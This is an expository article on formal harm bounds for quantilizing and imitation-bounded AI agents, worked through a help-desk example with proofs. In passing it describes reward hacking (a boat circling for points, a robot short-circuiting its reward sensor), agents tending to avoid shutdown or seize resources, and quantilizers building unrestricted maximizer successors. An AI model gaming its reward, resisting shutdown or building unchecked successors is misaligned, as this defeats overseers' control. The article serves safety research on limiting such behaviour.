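# Formal harm bounds for quantilizing, pessimistic and imitation-bounded agents

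## What a harm bound says and what it is measured against

In AI safety research, a harm bound is a theorem that limits how much damage an AI agent can do by tying its behaviour to something people already trust, such as the range of actions a person would ordinarily take, a human whose work the agent imitates, or a mentor who can make a decision in the agent's place. This work goes back about a decade to Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. GreaterWrong's index of forum posts, *Quantilization*, lists a post of hers from September 2015. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) credits her 2016 paper with the first formal proposal for addressing the problem behind these theorems.

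The problem is that an optimizer pursues the objective as written. Carey describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners by trial and error. It maximized its score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without ever finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the agent is often doing exactly what was specified. The boat's behavior was harmless, but Taylor's example in MIRI's *New paper* is a program that has to make money on the stock market, without regard to whether it causes a crash.

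It is less clear how readily capable systems do this outside the laboratory. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put frontier language models into small text-based worlds, where, with no training on the task, they earned high observed reward while failing hidden safety objectives. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds a weak positive signal in two studies, neither of which establishes how easily the behaviour would emerge in realistic deployment. A harm bound does not depend on how often the behaviour occurs, because it limits what an optimizer could do with a flawed objective.

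The proposals with theorems pick some behaviour whose harm people already accept and limit how far the agent may depart from it. They leave harm undefined, because subtracting a list of harms from the agent's objective would run into the original difficulty that whoever writes the list will leave something out. Suppose a human trader would cause a crash on one day in a million, and the agent never follows any course of action with more than 100 times the human's probability. Then the agent causes a crash on at most one day in ten thousand, even if nobody has defined a crash for it.

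The *proxy utility*, U, is the stated objective the agent optimizes, which may differ from what its designers want. The *trusted policy*, T, is behaviour that people consider acceptably safe, usually a human's. The *base distribution*, D, is the distribution over actions (or over whole policies) that a theorem uses as the baseline for measuring the agent's departures; it may equal the trusted policy or only approximate it. *Cost*, c(a), is a non-negative measure of the harm from an action a. The agent is not given this cost, but the theorem must still cover it. The *density ratio* of an action is its probability under the agent's policy divided by its probability under the base distribution.

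Carey makes the same distinction by splitting the designers' true measure of performance into an explicit reward, which the agent has, and an implicit reward, which it lacks. When the implicit reward is never positive, cost is the implicit reward with its sign reversed.

### The density-ratio inequality

Write P(a) for the probability that the agent gives to action a, and cost(P) for its expected cost, the sum of P(a)·c(a) over all actions. Suppose there is a number C such that P(a) ≤ C·D(a) for every action. Then

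cost(P) = Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ C·D(a)·c(a) = C·cost(D).

The middle step multiplies each inequality by c(a) and adds the results. The proof does not use the proxy utility, and its only assumption about the cost is that it is never negative. The agent must also never take an action that the base distribution never takes.

Consider an agent that runs a help desk, with the number of tickets closed per day as its proxy utility.

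| Action | Base D | Tickets closed (U) | Cost c | Capped agent P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tickets in order | 0.50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the easy tickets first | 0.30 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Reply with stock text | 0.19 | 40 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Close every ticket unread | 0.01 | 100 | 200 | 0.05 |

The agent has no access to the cost column. Sampling from the base distribution closes 27.6 tickets on average, at an expected cost of 3.25. A pure maximizer closes every ticket unread, at a cost of 200, about 62 times the base's. Now cap the density ratio at C = 5. The agent can put at most 0.05 on closing tickets unread and at most 0.95 on stock replies, which together use up all its probability. It closes 43 tickets at an expected cost of 14.75, under the ceiling of 5 × 3.25 = 16.25. (This agent is a quantilizer, one that samples from the best fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy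 utility; here q is one fifth.)

The bound holds for any non-negative costs. If stock replies cost 10 and everything else is harmless, the base's expected cost is 1.9 and the capped agent's is 9.5, exactly five times as much. All the harm may come from the action with the largest density ratio, so a designer who knows nothing about the harm cannot use a smaller constant. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) shows in general that, over all non-negative functions, the largest ratio between the two expectations equals the largest density ratio.

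The bound can fail if costs can be negative. Suppose answering tickets in order has a benefit nobody wrote down, and we enter it in the table as a cost of −6.5. The base's expected cost drops to zero because the benefit cancels the harm of the other three actions. The capped agent never answers tickets in order, so its expected cost stays at 14.75, which exceeds any multiple of zero. Carey proves more generally that if the implicit reward can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, any strategy other than copying the demonstrations exactly can perform arbitrarily badly, even when the demonstrations do well.

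A designer can restore the condition by counting only losses, so that an action that leaves things better than doing nothing has zero cost. But gains then no longer offset losses in the base's expected cost. Where ordinary actions have large effects in both directions, that expected cost may be so high that a bound of five times as much gives no reassurance. MIRI mentions such settings among those where Taylor found that her agents behave poorly.

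### Cost, events and regret

The inequality limits expected cost, but some theorems about agents limit other quantities, such as the probability of an event. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines an event as a set of possible histories, for example the histories after which the next action will likely send an email to the White House. A cap on the density ratio also bounds the probability of an event. If the cost is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, expected cost equals the event's probability, so the agent is at most C times as likely as the base to bring the event about. This holds for every event simultaneously, including those nobody has thought of. Some agents that can ask a mentor for help also have event bounds, but those bounds rest on different arguments.

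An expected-cost bound also limits the probability of rare disasters, though less tightly. An agent with an expected cost of 14.75 can incur a cost of 200 with probability at most 14.75/200, or about 7%. The capped agent in the table does so 5% of the time.

Regret is the reward a comparison policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. A regret bound limits this shortfall, and whether it also limits harm depends on what the reward includes. If the reward is tickets closed, the pure maximizer at the help desk has no regret against any policy, yet it does the most damage. A regret bound can imply a harm bound under further assumptions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a bound on a learned policy's total regret to bound its excess harm relative to the optimal policy. The derivation needs a margin condition, which roughly requires that the best action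 be only slightly better than the second best in few situations.

### Measuring the distance from the base

A cap on the density ratio applies to each action separately. Many proposals instead control a single summary of the distance between agent and base, and three such summaries are common. The capped agent is a convenient example because its density ratio is 5 for every action it takes.

- KL divergence, KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a)·ln(P(a)/D(a)), is the average log density ratio under P, in units called nats. For the capped agent it is ln 5, about 1.61 nats.
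- Chi-squared divergence, χ²(P‖D) = Σ D(a)·(P(a)/D(a))² − 1, is the average squared density ratio under the base distribution, minus one. For the capped agent it is 0.2 × 25 − 1 = 4.
- Total variation distance, TV(P, D) = ½ Σ |P(a) − D(a)|, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and D give to any set of actions. For the capped agent it is 0.80.

KL(P‖D) is infinite if P assigns positive probability to any event that has zero probability under D (*Frequentist Guarantees of Distributed (Non)-Bayesian Inference*, 2023). *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) defines total variation without the factor of one half, so its values are twice those given by the convention that includes it.

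According to the same 2012 paper, KL is at most ln(1 + χ²), which is at most the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Capping the ratio at C therefore keeps KL to at most ln C and χ² to at most C − 1, and the capped agent reaches both limits.

The converse does not hold. An agent that samples from the base distribution 95% of the time and closes every ticket unread the other 5% has a KL divergence from the base of only 0.06 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 0.25 and a total variation distance of 0.05. Its expected cost is still 13.1, nearly as high as the capped agent's, because all the probability it shifts goes to the one disastrous action.

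The measures also respond differently to rare actions. If the base distribution closes tickets unread one time in a million instead of one in a hundred, while the agent still forces that action 5% of the time, total variation barely changes, but KL rises to about 0.5 nats and chi-squared to about 2,500. Of the three, chi-squared grows fastest with large probability ratios, while total variation does not depend on the ratios themselves.

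### Which distribution comes first

KL divergence is asymmetric, which matters for harm bounds. KL(P‖D) is an average over the actions P takes, so it is infinite if P ever takes an action that D never takes, while actions that P never takes add nothing to it, however likely they are under D.

Designers who penalize an agent for leaving its base normally use KL(agent‖base). Cohen and colleagues describe this as the safety-conscious direction, since the penalty is high when the agent favours an action that the base makes very unlikely. Learning a base uses the opposite direction. There is no formula for how a careful person runs a help desk, so developers train a model to predict that person's recorded actions. The usual loss is the average of −ln(model's probability) over those actions. *Stable Global Weighting of Flow Mixtures using Simplex Exponential Moving Average* (2026) shows that this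 loss equals KL(data‖model) plus the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. Training on prediction loss therefore shrinks KL(trusted‖model). Cohen and colleagues note that language models are also trained toward this objective.

Suppose that D in the help desk example is such a learned base, and that it closes tickets unread 1% of the time. The trusted policy T never does this, and it takes the other three actions in the same proportions as D. Then KL(T‖D) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, which is an excellent score for a predictor, but KL(D‖T) is infinite. If D had instead given zero probability to taking the easy tickets first, which T does 30% of the time, its prediction loss would have been infinite. Training therefore makes the model cover what the trusted policy does, but barely penalizes a small weight on actions the trusted policy never takes.

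Researchers call KL(trusted‖model) mass-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking. The mass-covering direction doesn't by itself force a model to put probability on sequences outside its data, although *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) claims that it does. A model flexible enough to reproduce the trusted distribution exactly reaches a KL of zero without putting probability on anything that distribution avoids. The model spreads probability more widely when it cannot match its target. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates this with a one-peaked student distribution that has to imitate a two-peaked teacher.

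A low prediction loss gives some assurance. Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* (2026) applies to the training of diffusion models, limits total variation to √(KL/2). At the help desk, this means the probabilities that T and D give to any set of actions differ by at most about 0.07. But a harm bound needs a limit on the ratio of these probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality limits only their difference. An action whose probability rises from zero to 0.01 stays well within that limit, even though the ratio is infinite.

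The density-ratio inequality still holds here, so the capped agent's expected cost is at most five times that of D. But people trust T, which never closes tickets unread, whereas the agent does so one time in twenty. Cohen and colleagues ask, for KL penalties, how confident anyone can be that an agent close to its base is also close to the trusted policy when the base only approximates that policy. The same gap arises in practice for quantilizers. In his experiments, Carey had only trajectories sampled from the base distribution, not the distribution itself, and he lists this among the sources of error that could undermine the theoretical guarantees. Every proposal that measures harm against a base has to address whether its guarantee still holds when the base is a model that learned from samples of the trusted policy.

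## The quantilizer with a known base distribution

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the simplest agent with a harm bound. Its theorems assume that the agent knows the base distribution D and can compute the expected proxy utility of every action, so they don't address learning the base from samples. Taylor's paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, is listed among AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop papers. GreaterWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

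MIRI presents the idea as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for a good enough action instead of looking for the best one. A plain satisficer accepts any action above some score, including the most extreme one available. A quantilizer picks at random among the high-scoring actions and is more likely to pick those that are more common under the base distribution. MIRI's example is a system that has to cure cancer. It could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness, and a flawed proxy utility might score that plan highly. But people hardly ever act that way, so a quantilizer with a base distribution of human actions is unlikely to choose it.

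### Definition and cost bound

Fix a number q greater than 0 and at most 1. Rank the actions by expected proxy utility, best first, and go down the ranking adding up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. Call the action where this happens the threshold action, and write S for the total base probability of the actions above it. The q-quantilizer chooses action a with probability

- D(a)/q if a ranks above the threshold action,
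- 1 − S/q if a is the threshold action,
- 0 if a ranks below it.

The threshold action gets the remaining probability. In the help desk example with q = 0.1, closing tickets unread ranks first and gets probability 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. Adding stock replies raises the running total of base probability from 0.01 to 0.20, which exceeds q, so stock replies are the threshold action and get the remaining 0.9. The quantilizer never answers tickets in order or takes the easy ones first.

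When several actions tie at the threshold, Carey follows Taylor in ordering them arbitrarily, while *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. When q is 1, the quantilizer is the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it ends up always taking the best action to which the base distribution gives any probability.

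No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base. Above the threshold the ratio is exactly 1/q, by definition. For the threshold action, call it t, the running total reaches q only once t is included, so S + D(t) ≥ q. Subtracting S and dividing by q gives D(t)/q ≥ 1 − S/q, and the right-hand side is the probability that the quantilizer gives to t. The density-ratio inequality with C = 1/q then yields

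cost(Q) ≤ cost(D)/q

for every non-negative cost. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the base's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

With the same costs as before, lowering q has these effects:

| q | Chance of closing unread | Tickets closed (U) | Expected cost | Bound (3.25/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 27.6 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 35.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
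| 0.2 | 0.05 | 43 | 14.75 | 16.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 46 | 24.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 52 | 44 | 65 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 100 | 200 | 325 |

Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the proxy utility, tickets closed, by about 31% and makes the bound five times as high. At q = 0.5 the expected cost equals the bound, because the quantilizer drops only one action, which is harmless, and doubles the probability of every harmful action. At q = 0.01 the agent is a pure maximizer, so any smaller q would loosen the bound without changing the agent's behaviour.

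### Why no other strategy does better

Many other agents also keep their density ratios under 1/q. Taylor proved that none of them gets more proxy utility than the quantilizer, and she put the result in the title of her September 2015 post, *Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint*. In symbols, consider every distribution P over actions that satisfies

cost(P) ≤ cost(D)/q for every non-negative cost c.

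Among these, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility, Σ P(a)·U(a).

The first step of the proof shows that any P satisfying the constraint on costs must have P(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a. Suppose instead that P gives some action b a probability greater than D(b)/q. Let the cost be 1 for b and 0 for every other action. Then cost(P) = P(b) and cost(D) = D(b), so cost(P) > cost(D)/q, which violates the constraint.

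Let Q be the quantilizer, P any distribution that obeys this cap, and M the proxy utility of the threshold action. For an action above the threshold, U(a) is at least M, and Q(a) is at least P(a) because Q gives that action as much probability as the cap allows. For an action below the threshold, U(a) is at most M, and Q(a) is zero, so it is at most P(a). The product (Q(a) − P(a))·(U(a) − M) is therefore at least zero in both cases, and it is exactly zero at the threshold, so the products sum to at least zero over all actions. M drops out of this sum because Q and P each add up to one, which leaves Σ Q(a)·U(a) ≥ Σ P(a)·U(a).

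The help desk agent that samples from the base 95% of the time and closes every ticket unread the other 5% has a worst-case guarantee of a factor of 5.95, because its total probability of closing tickets unread is 0.0595, or 5.95 times the base's. It closes 31.2 tickets a day on average, while a quantilizer with the same guarantee (q of about 0.168) closes 43.6.

With the harm values in the example, however, the quantilizer also does more damage, 16.6 against 13.1. The theorem compares strategies by the harm they could do in the worst case, and it assumes designers know nothing about harm except that it is never negative. Designers who know more can do better. Suppose they are sure that nobody can handle 100 tickets a day properly, so they forbid that action and otherwise keep the cap of 5. The agent then sends stock replies 95% of the time and takes the easy tickets first 5% of the time.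 It closes 39.5 tickets with an expected harm of 4.8, while the 0.2-quantilizer closes 43 with an expected harm of 14.75. Cutting off the top of the ranking makes sense if the proxy utility goes wrong mainly at its extremes, but it relies on a belief about where the harm lies, which the original theorem does not need.

### Guarantees for overall performance

Because designers usually care about benefits as well as harm, Carey asks which strategy guarantees the best total performance, U(a) + I(a), where U is the explicit reward and I is the implicit one. No strategy can guarantee anything if I is completely arbitrary, so he assumes that the demonstrations are informative about it. A base distribution D demonstrates I *k-adequately* if the expected implicit reward under D is at least −k. A good teacher may therefore leave something out of the instructions, but must then demonstrate it well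 enough to lose no more than k on it, on average.

Each strategy's guarantee is its expected performance under the worst I that D demonstrates k-adequately. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on how good or bad the implicit reward is allowed to be.

**If the implicit reward has an upper limit c**, some quantilizer gives the best guarantee. Taylor proved this for c = 0, where the omitted part consists only of losses, and Carey extends it slightly. The trick is to treat c − I(a), the amount by which an action falls short of the limit, as a cost. It is never negative, and its expectation under the base is at most c + k. The quantilizer's expectation is therefore at most (c + k)/q, which rearranges to

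E[I] under Q ≥ −k/q − (1 − q)·c/q.

This result covers the earlier case in which answering tickets in order has a hidden benefit of 6.5 and the plain cost bound fails. In that case k is 0 and c is 6.5, so Carey's formula limits the 0.2-quantilizer's expected hidden loss to 26. The actual loss is 14.75.

No other strategy has a better guarantee. Suppose a strategy uses only actions the base sometimes takes, and its largest density ratio is 1/q. In the worst case, all the hidden loss falls on the action with that ratio, and every other action earns the full hidden benefit c. The strategy's implicit reward then equals the lower limit for a q-quantilizer, and by Taylor's optimality theorem its explicit reward is no higher than the quantilizer's. A strategy that takes an action the base never takes has an even worse guarantee, because the demonstrations put no limit on how bad that action is.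 Carey points out that this rules out some common ways of mixing imitation with optimization. If actions vary continuously, each single action has base probability zero, so an algorithm that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations has no guarantee.

**If the implicit reward has only a lower limit, −c**, hidden losses are bounded but hidden benefits are not. The maximizer is then guaranteed at least its highest explicit reward minus c, and imitation is guaranteed at least the base's average explicit reward minus k. If a quantilizer drops some actions altogether, then in the worst case every action it still takes carries the maximum loss, while the dropped actions have hidden benefits large enough to keep the demonstrations k-adequate. The quantilizer then suffers the full loss c, as the maximizer does, and earns less explicit reward.

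Suppose k is 2 at the help desk. If the limit on losses is 10, the maximizer's guarantee is 90, the 0.2-quantilizer's is 33 and imitation's is 25.6. If the limit is 200, the maximizer's guarantee falls to −100 and the quantilizer's to −157, while imitation's stays at 25.6. Either maximizing or imitating gives the best guarantee, depending on how k compares with c.

As printed, Carey's theorem for this case is too strong. According to the theorem, every strategy has some k-adequate implicit reward under which it performs no better than either the maximizer's guarantee or the imitator's. The maximizer is a counterexample when the loss limit is 10, because it is certain of 90 and the imitator's guarantee is only 25.6. The proof shows that a strategy's guarantee is at most a weighted average of those two numbers, which can exceed the smaller but not the larger. The conclusion that quantilizing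 never beats the better of maximizing and imitating therefore still holds.

**If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction**, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the base does and another less often. Suppose the more frequent action has a hidden loss and the less frequent one has a hidden gain, and the two cancel under the base. The demonstrations then have no net loss, however large the two amounts are. For example, the 0.2-quantilizer sends stock replies five times as often as the base and never answers tickets in order. If the base's expected loss from stock replies and its expected gain from answering in order are both X, the base has no net loss and the quantilizer loses 5X, for any X.

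A quantilizer is therefore more useful when the designers' omissions are mostly prohibitions. A help desk whose instructions omit rules about rudeness or privacy fits the upper-limit case fairly well, because no ordinary action there is enormously better than it looks. An agent that makes decisions for a national economy does not fit it, because its ordinary choices could have huge unrecorded benefits that a quantilizer would stop producing. Carey concludes that, in theory, quantilization gives useful guarantees only when the possible implicit reward is bounded above.

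### Choosing q without knowing the base's cost

The factor 1/q multiplies a number that the designers do not have, the expected cost of the base distribution. To see how much this matters, suppose one ticket is worth one unit of cost and the omitted part consists only of losses. A quantilizer's guarantee is then its expected number of tickets minus k/q. The q with the best guarantee at the help desk depends heavily on k:

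| Base's expected hidden loss k | Best q |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 0.01 (always close unread) |
| 0.6 to 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 2.6 to 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Above 7.6 | 1 (imitate) |

The true value of k is 3.25, so the right choice is 0.5, which guarantees 28.7. A designer who thinks that k is 1 picks 0.2 and gets 28.25, which is only slightly less, but they believed they were guaranteed 38. A designer who thinks that k is 0.5 picks 0.01, expects at least 50 and gets −100. Underestimating the harm in ordinary behaviour by a few units is enough to turn the quantilizer into a maximizer.

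Designers can reply that they can use records of the trusted policy to bound how often it causes a disaster. If people have done a job 10,000 times without one, then with 95% confidence they cause one at most about 3 times in 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer based on those people would cause a disaster at most 0.3% of the time, which may be acceptable. For a 0.001-quantilizer, the limit is 30%. This reply works for moderate q, but only for disasters that would show up in the records, and it doesn't limit how bad a disaster could be. A loss that nobody recognizes as one would also be missing from the estimate of k.

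MIRI also mentions a variant that Taylor calls targeted-impact quantilization. Designers require the agent to have low impact only in a specified domain, hoping to gain more of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional rise in harm. However, they would still need to list the domains that matter, and a harm bound is meant to make that kind of list unnecessary.

### Quantilizing as a few bits of choice

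Another objection is that a quantilizer is little different from a maximizer that can output only a few bits. In a long list of actions drawn at random from the base distribution, about a fraction q of the entries belong to the top q, so the first 3/q entries contain at least one top-q action about 95% of the time. Naming one of these 3/q entries takes about log₂(1/q) + 1.6 bits. A maximizer that can only name an entry therefore does about as well as a q-quantilizer. The log₂(1/q) term is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = 10⁻⁶.

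The comparison also works in the other direction if the base gives every strategy that fits into n bits a probability of at least 2^−(n+d), for some constant d. Strategies at least as good as the best n-bit strategy then make up at least that fraction of the base, so a quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+d) always picks one of them. The critic concludes that quantilizing amounts to restricting an AI's output, which MIRI researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory as a way to control a powerful system.

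The argument correctly describes how much a quantilizer can achieve, but it is much weaker as an argument about harm, because harm depends on the options being selected from. The argument's second direction needs a base in which every short strategy is reasonably likely, something close to random computer programs. If the base is a person at a help desk, two bits of selection amount to a choice among four things that person might have done that day. A maximizer choosing from a fresh random list of N entries also has a harm bound. The probability that a given action appears on the list is at most N times its base probability, so the maximizer takes that action with at most that probability.

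The objection does show how much a quantilizer's usefulness depends on its base distribution. If a robot's base distribution is random motor commands, nearly every sample is useless twitching. Getting it to make coffee would take an astronomically small q, and the factor 1/q would then make the bound too large to be informative. With a base distribution of human actions, useful behaviour is common enough that the quantilizer can find it with a moderate q.

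### A uniform base over outcomes

A designer without a record of human behaviour might use a uniform base, which gives every possible outcome the same probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* both analyse quantilizers with this base, among other decision rules. A decision rule is retargetable, roughly, if changing which outcomes have high utility changes which outcomes it brings about. With a uniform base, a quantilizer's choice depends only on how the utilities rank the outcomes, so the quantilizer has no built-in tendency to avoid any outcome.

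Suppose there are 100 outcomes. In 90 of them the AI system is still running, and in the other 10 its operators have shut it down. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the ten outcomes with the highest utility. In about a third of the ways to assign a hundred different utilities to these outcomes, the system is still running in all of the top ten. In more than 99.9% of the assignments, the system is more likely than not to keep running. This is because it keeps running in most of the outcomes, not because it has a special wish to survive. Outcomes that require money or control over other resources are favored for the same reason, if those resources open up more possibilities than they close off.

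Taylor's theorem still holds in this example but gives no protection. If continuing to run against the operators' wishes has a cost of 1, the uniform base has an expected cost of 0.9. The theorem's bound is ten times that, or 9, but no agent's cost can exceed 1. The mistake is treating the uniform distribution as safe when 90% of it is harmful. MIRI's account of why quantilizers should avoid seizing resources depends on such plans being very unlikely under the base distribution. A uniform distribution over outcomes does not meet that condition, though a distribution over what people do may.

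### Successors that do not quantilize

A quantilizer's possible actions include building or switching on another agent. Critics of satisficing have long pointed out that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would be very effective at reaching a good-enough score. MIRI replies that maximizing is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If delegating decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will almost never do it either, even when it would raise expected utility.

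The strength of this reply depends on how rare delegation is under the base distribution. If people in the agent's position would hand their work to an unrestricted maximizer once in a million occasions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand. If they would do it once in a thousand, the limit rises to one in ten, and delegation scores so well that the quantilizer will probably reach it. Software engineers routinely write optimizers, so delegation may not be rare at all under a base distribution modelled on them.

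The cost bound formally covers plans to build a successor agent, provided the cost of building it includes everything the successor later does. But the quantilizer ranks actions by proxy utility alone, so it has no reason to make the successor a quantilizer, and a successor that maximizes will usually score higher than a restrained one. The quantilizer's restraint comes from sampling at random from the base distribution, and it applies only to the quantilizer's own choice of action. A designer who wants later systems to quantilize as well has to find a base distribution in which people who build agents nearly always build restrained ones, or separately forbid the building of agents.

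## Quantilizing over many steps

The quantilizer's cost bound covers a single decision, but most tasks involve many decisions. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Suppose a program trades a commodity for ten days. Each day, a human trader would buy one unit with probability 0.1, independently of earlier days, and the program's proxy utility always ranks buying first. No single purchase harms anyone, but a trader who buys on all ten days controls the market and can cut off everyone else's supply. The human would do this with a probability of one in ten billion. A program that applies a 0.1-quantilizer each day buys every day, so it always ends up controlling the market.

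### How density ratios multiply

The probability of a trajectory (a full sequence of situations and actions) is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whoever takes it, so the environment's probabilities cancel when we divide the agent's trajectory probability by the base's. This leaves a product of T density ratios, one per step. Each can be as large as 1/q, so the ratio for the whole trajectory can reach (1/q)^T. For q = 0.1 and ten steps, this maximum is ten billion, and the trading program reaches it.

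A bound this large is uninformative for most disasters. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution, the bound is ten billion times that, or 10,000, but a probability can never exceed 1 anyway.

The designer could make each step more cautious. To keep the factor for a ten-step trajectory at 10, each step needs a q of about 0.79, so the agent drops only the lowest-ranked 21% of the base's behaviour. Over a hundred steps q has to be about 0.977, and the agent is close to being an imitator. (The logarithms of the ratios add up across steps, which is why some proposals set a KL budget for a whole episode.)

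### Choosing a whole policy once

The agent can also quantilize only once, before the task begins, by treating whole policies as the actions. It draws a policy from the top fraction q of a base distribution over policies and follows it to the end. The factor of 1/q from the single-decision theorem then applies to the whole task, even if the harm comes from a combination of steps. With q = 0.1, the trading program corners the market at most once in a billion attempts. The agent must keep its original policy, because if it draws a new one from the top tenth halfway through, the factor becomes 100.

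This protection greatly reduces performance on long tasks. Over a hundred days at the help desk, if the base distribution handles each day independently, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each day closes 46 tickets a day. One that chooses a whole hundred-day sequence from the top tenth closes just under 30 a day, only slightly more than the base's 27.6, because good and bad days average out in nearly every sequence. A quantilizer that chooses day by day with q = 0.977 has the same guarantee for whole sequences and closes 27.8 a day.

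The cap also limits useful plans as much as equally rare harmful ones. If a valuable research project needs ten steps, each of which a person would take one time in ten, a 0.1-quantilizer over policies will almost never complete it.

The designer also needs a base distribution over policies and a way to search it. Drawing candidate policies takes little compute, but the agent has to estimate how well each one would do over the entire task. Records of human work are less informative about whole policies than about single actions, since a hundred days at the help desk provide a hundred examples of a day but only one of a hundred-day sequence.

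Carey handles multi-step tasks by treating policies as the actions. In his experiments, he ranks recorded episodes by proxy utility and trains a model to imitate the top fraction q. For a simulated hopping robot he had 3,835 episodes, so a 0.01-quantilizer learns from about 38 of them. His quantilizers had mixed results compared with plain imitation. One difficulty is that an episode can rank highly through luck, which an imitator cannot reproduce. Another is that the trained model acts one step at a time, so it can join pieces of different episodes into a trajectory that nobody demonstrated, and the factor of 1/q no longer automatically applies to it.

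### Quantilal control

The help desk agent that chooses afresh each day does have a good bound under a stronger assumption: each day's harm depends only on that day's action, and nothing the agent does changes the situations it meets later. Each day's expected harm is then at most 1/q times the base's, and so is the total, however many days there are. Taylor studied this case as a sequence of independent games whose utilities and harms add up.

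Many tasks fall between this case and one where harm can depend on the entire trajectory. Vanessa Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) completed a set of results on such tasks, known as quantilal control. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Actions can now affect later states, but cost must still add up over time, with the cost at each moment depending only on the current state.

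Write U(s) for the proxy utility of being in state s, and Z_P(s) for the share of its time that policy P spends there, with later steps counting for less if the designer discounts the future. Z_D(s) is the same share for the base policy D. The designer also picks a number η, the highest average cost that D might have, measured in units of proxy utility. The agent subtracts the unknown cost from its reward as a penalty, and chooses the policy with the best result under the worst penalty consistent with η. That amounts to maximizing

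Σ Z_P(s)·U(s) − η · max over s of Z_P(s)/Z_D(s).

The second term applies the density-ratio inequality to states instead of actions. The number of steps does not appear as an exponent because the ratio compares time spent in states rather than probabilities of trajectories.

If the help desk's state records only how the agent handled that day's tickets, the agent is an ordinary quantilizer that picks the q with the best guarantee, as in the single-decision case. In general, no such simple rule exists. An agent may have to pass through some states to reach others, so it cannot just sample from the top fraction of states.

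The best policy can still be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the step number. If an agent reaches the same state at the same step by several routes and behaves differently depending on the route, it can replace those behaviours with their average without changing the time it spends in each state. The objective depends only on those times, so the agent never needs to remember how it arrived. If the discount is geometric, so that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, a similar average over time removes the dependence on the step number and makes the policy stationary. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, which can always be deterministic, a quantilal policy may have to randomize.

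Computing the policy takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. A linear program finds the best guaranteed value together with the worst cost function. The algorithm then goes through the actions in each state and uses the same program to test how much probability it can force onto each one without lowering that value. This gives the policy to any desired accuracy, and Kosoy later showed that it can also be computed exactly in polynomial time. These results assume that the agent already knows how the environment works and how much time the base policy spends in each state.

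### Picking at random among high rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to a different failure, where the agent observes the wrong reward in some states. In the paper's example, a house robot finds that it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which gives it the maximum reading. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward. The two differ in at most m of the N states, and the agent doesn't know which ones.

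A useful regret bound has to assume some limit on corruption. If the observed reward could be wrong in any state and in any way, every agent's worst-case regret would be at least half that of the worst possible agent. Even when corruption is rare, an agent that maximizes observed reward can settle permanently in a corrupt state and earn almost no true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that the same can happen to an agent that knows about corruption and tries to infer the true reward, because it too settles in whichever state looks best.

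Their quantilising agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, goes there and stays. Let K be the number of states that pass the threshold. At most m of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those have a true reward of 0, while the rest have at least δ. The agent's expected long-run average true reward is therefore at least

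δ·(1 − m/K).

This is a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over states, with q = K/N. The uniform base gives some protection here because the theorem assumes that harmful states are rare. It gave none in the shutdown example, where 90% of outcomes were harmful.

To choose δ, the designer needs to know how K shrinks as the threshold rises. Everitt and colleagues assume high rewards are common enough that, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half the states must have a true reward of at least one half. K is then at least (1 − δ)·N. A higher threshold gives more reward when the agent picks an honest state, but it leaves fewer honest states, so corrupt states can make up a larger share of the choices. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √(m/N))².

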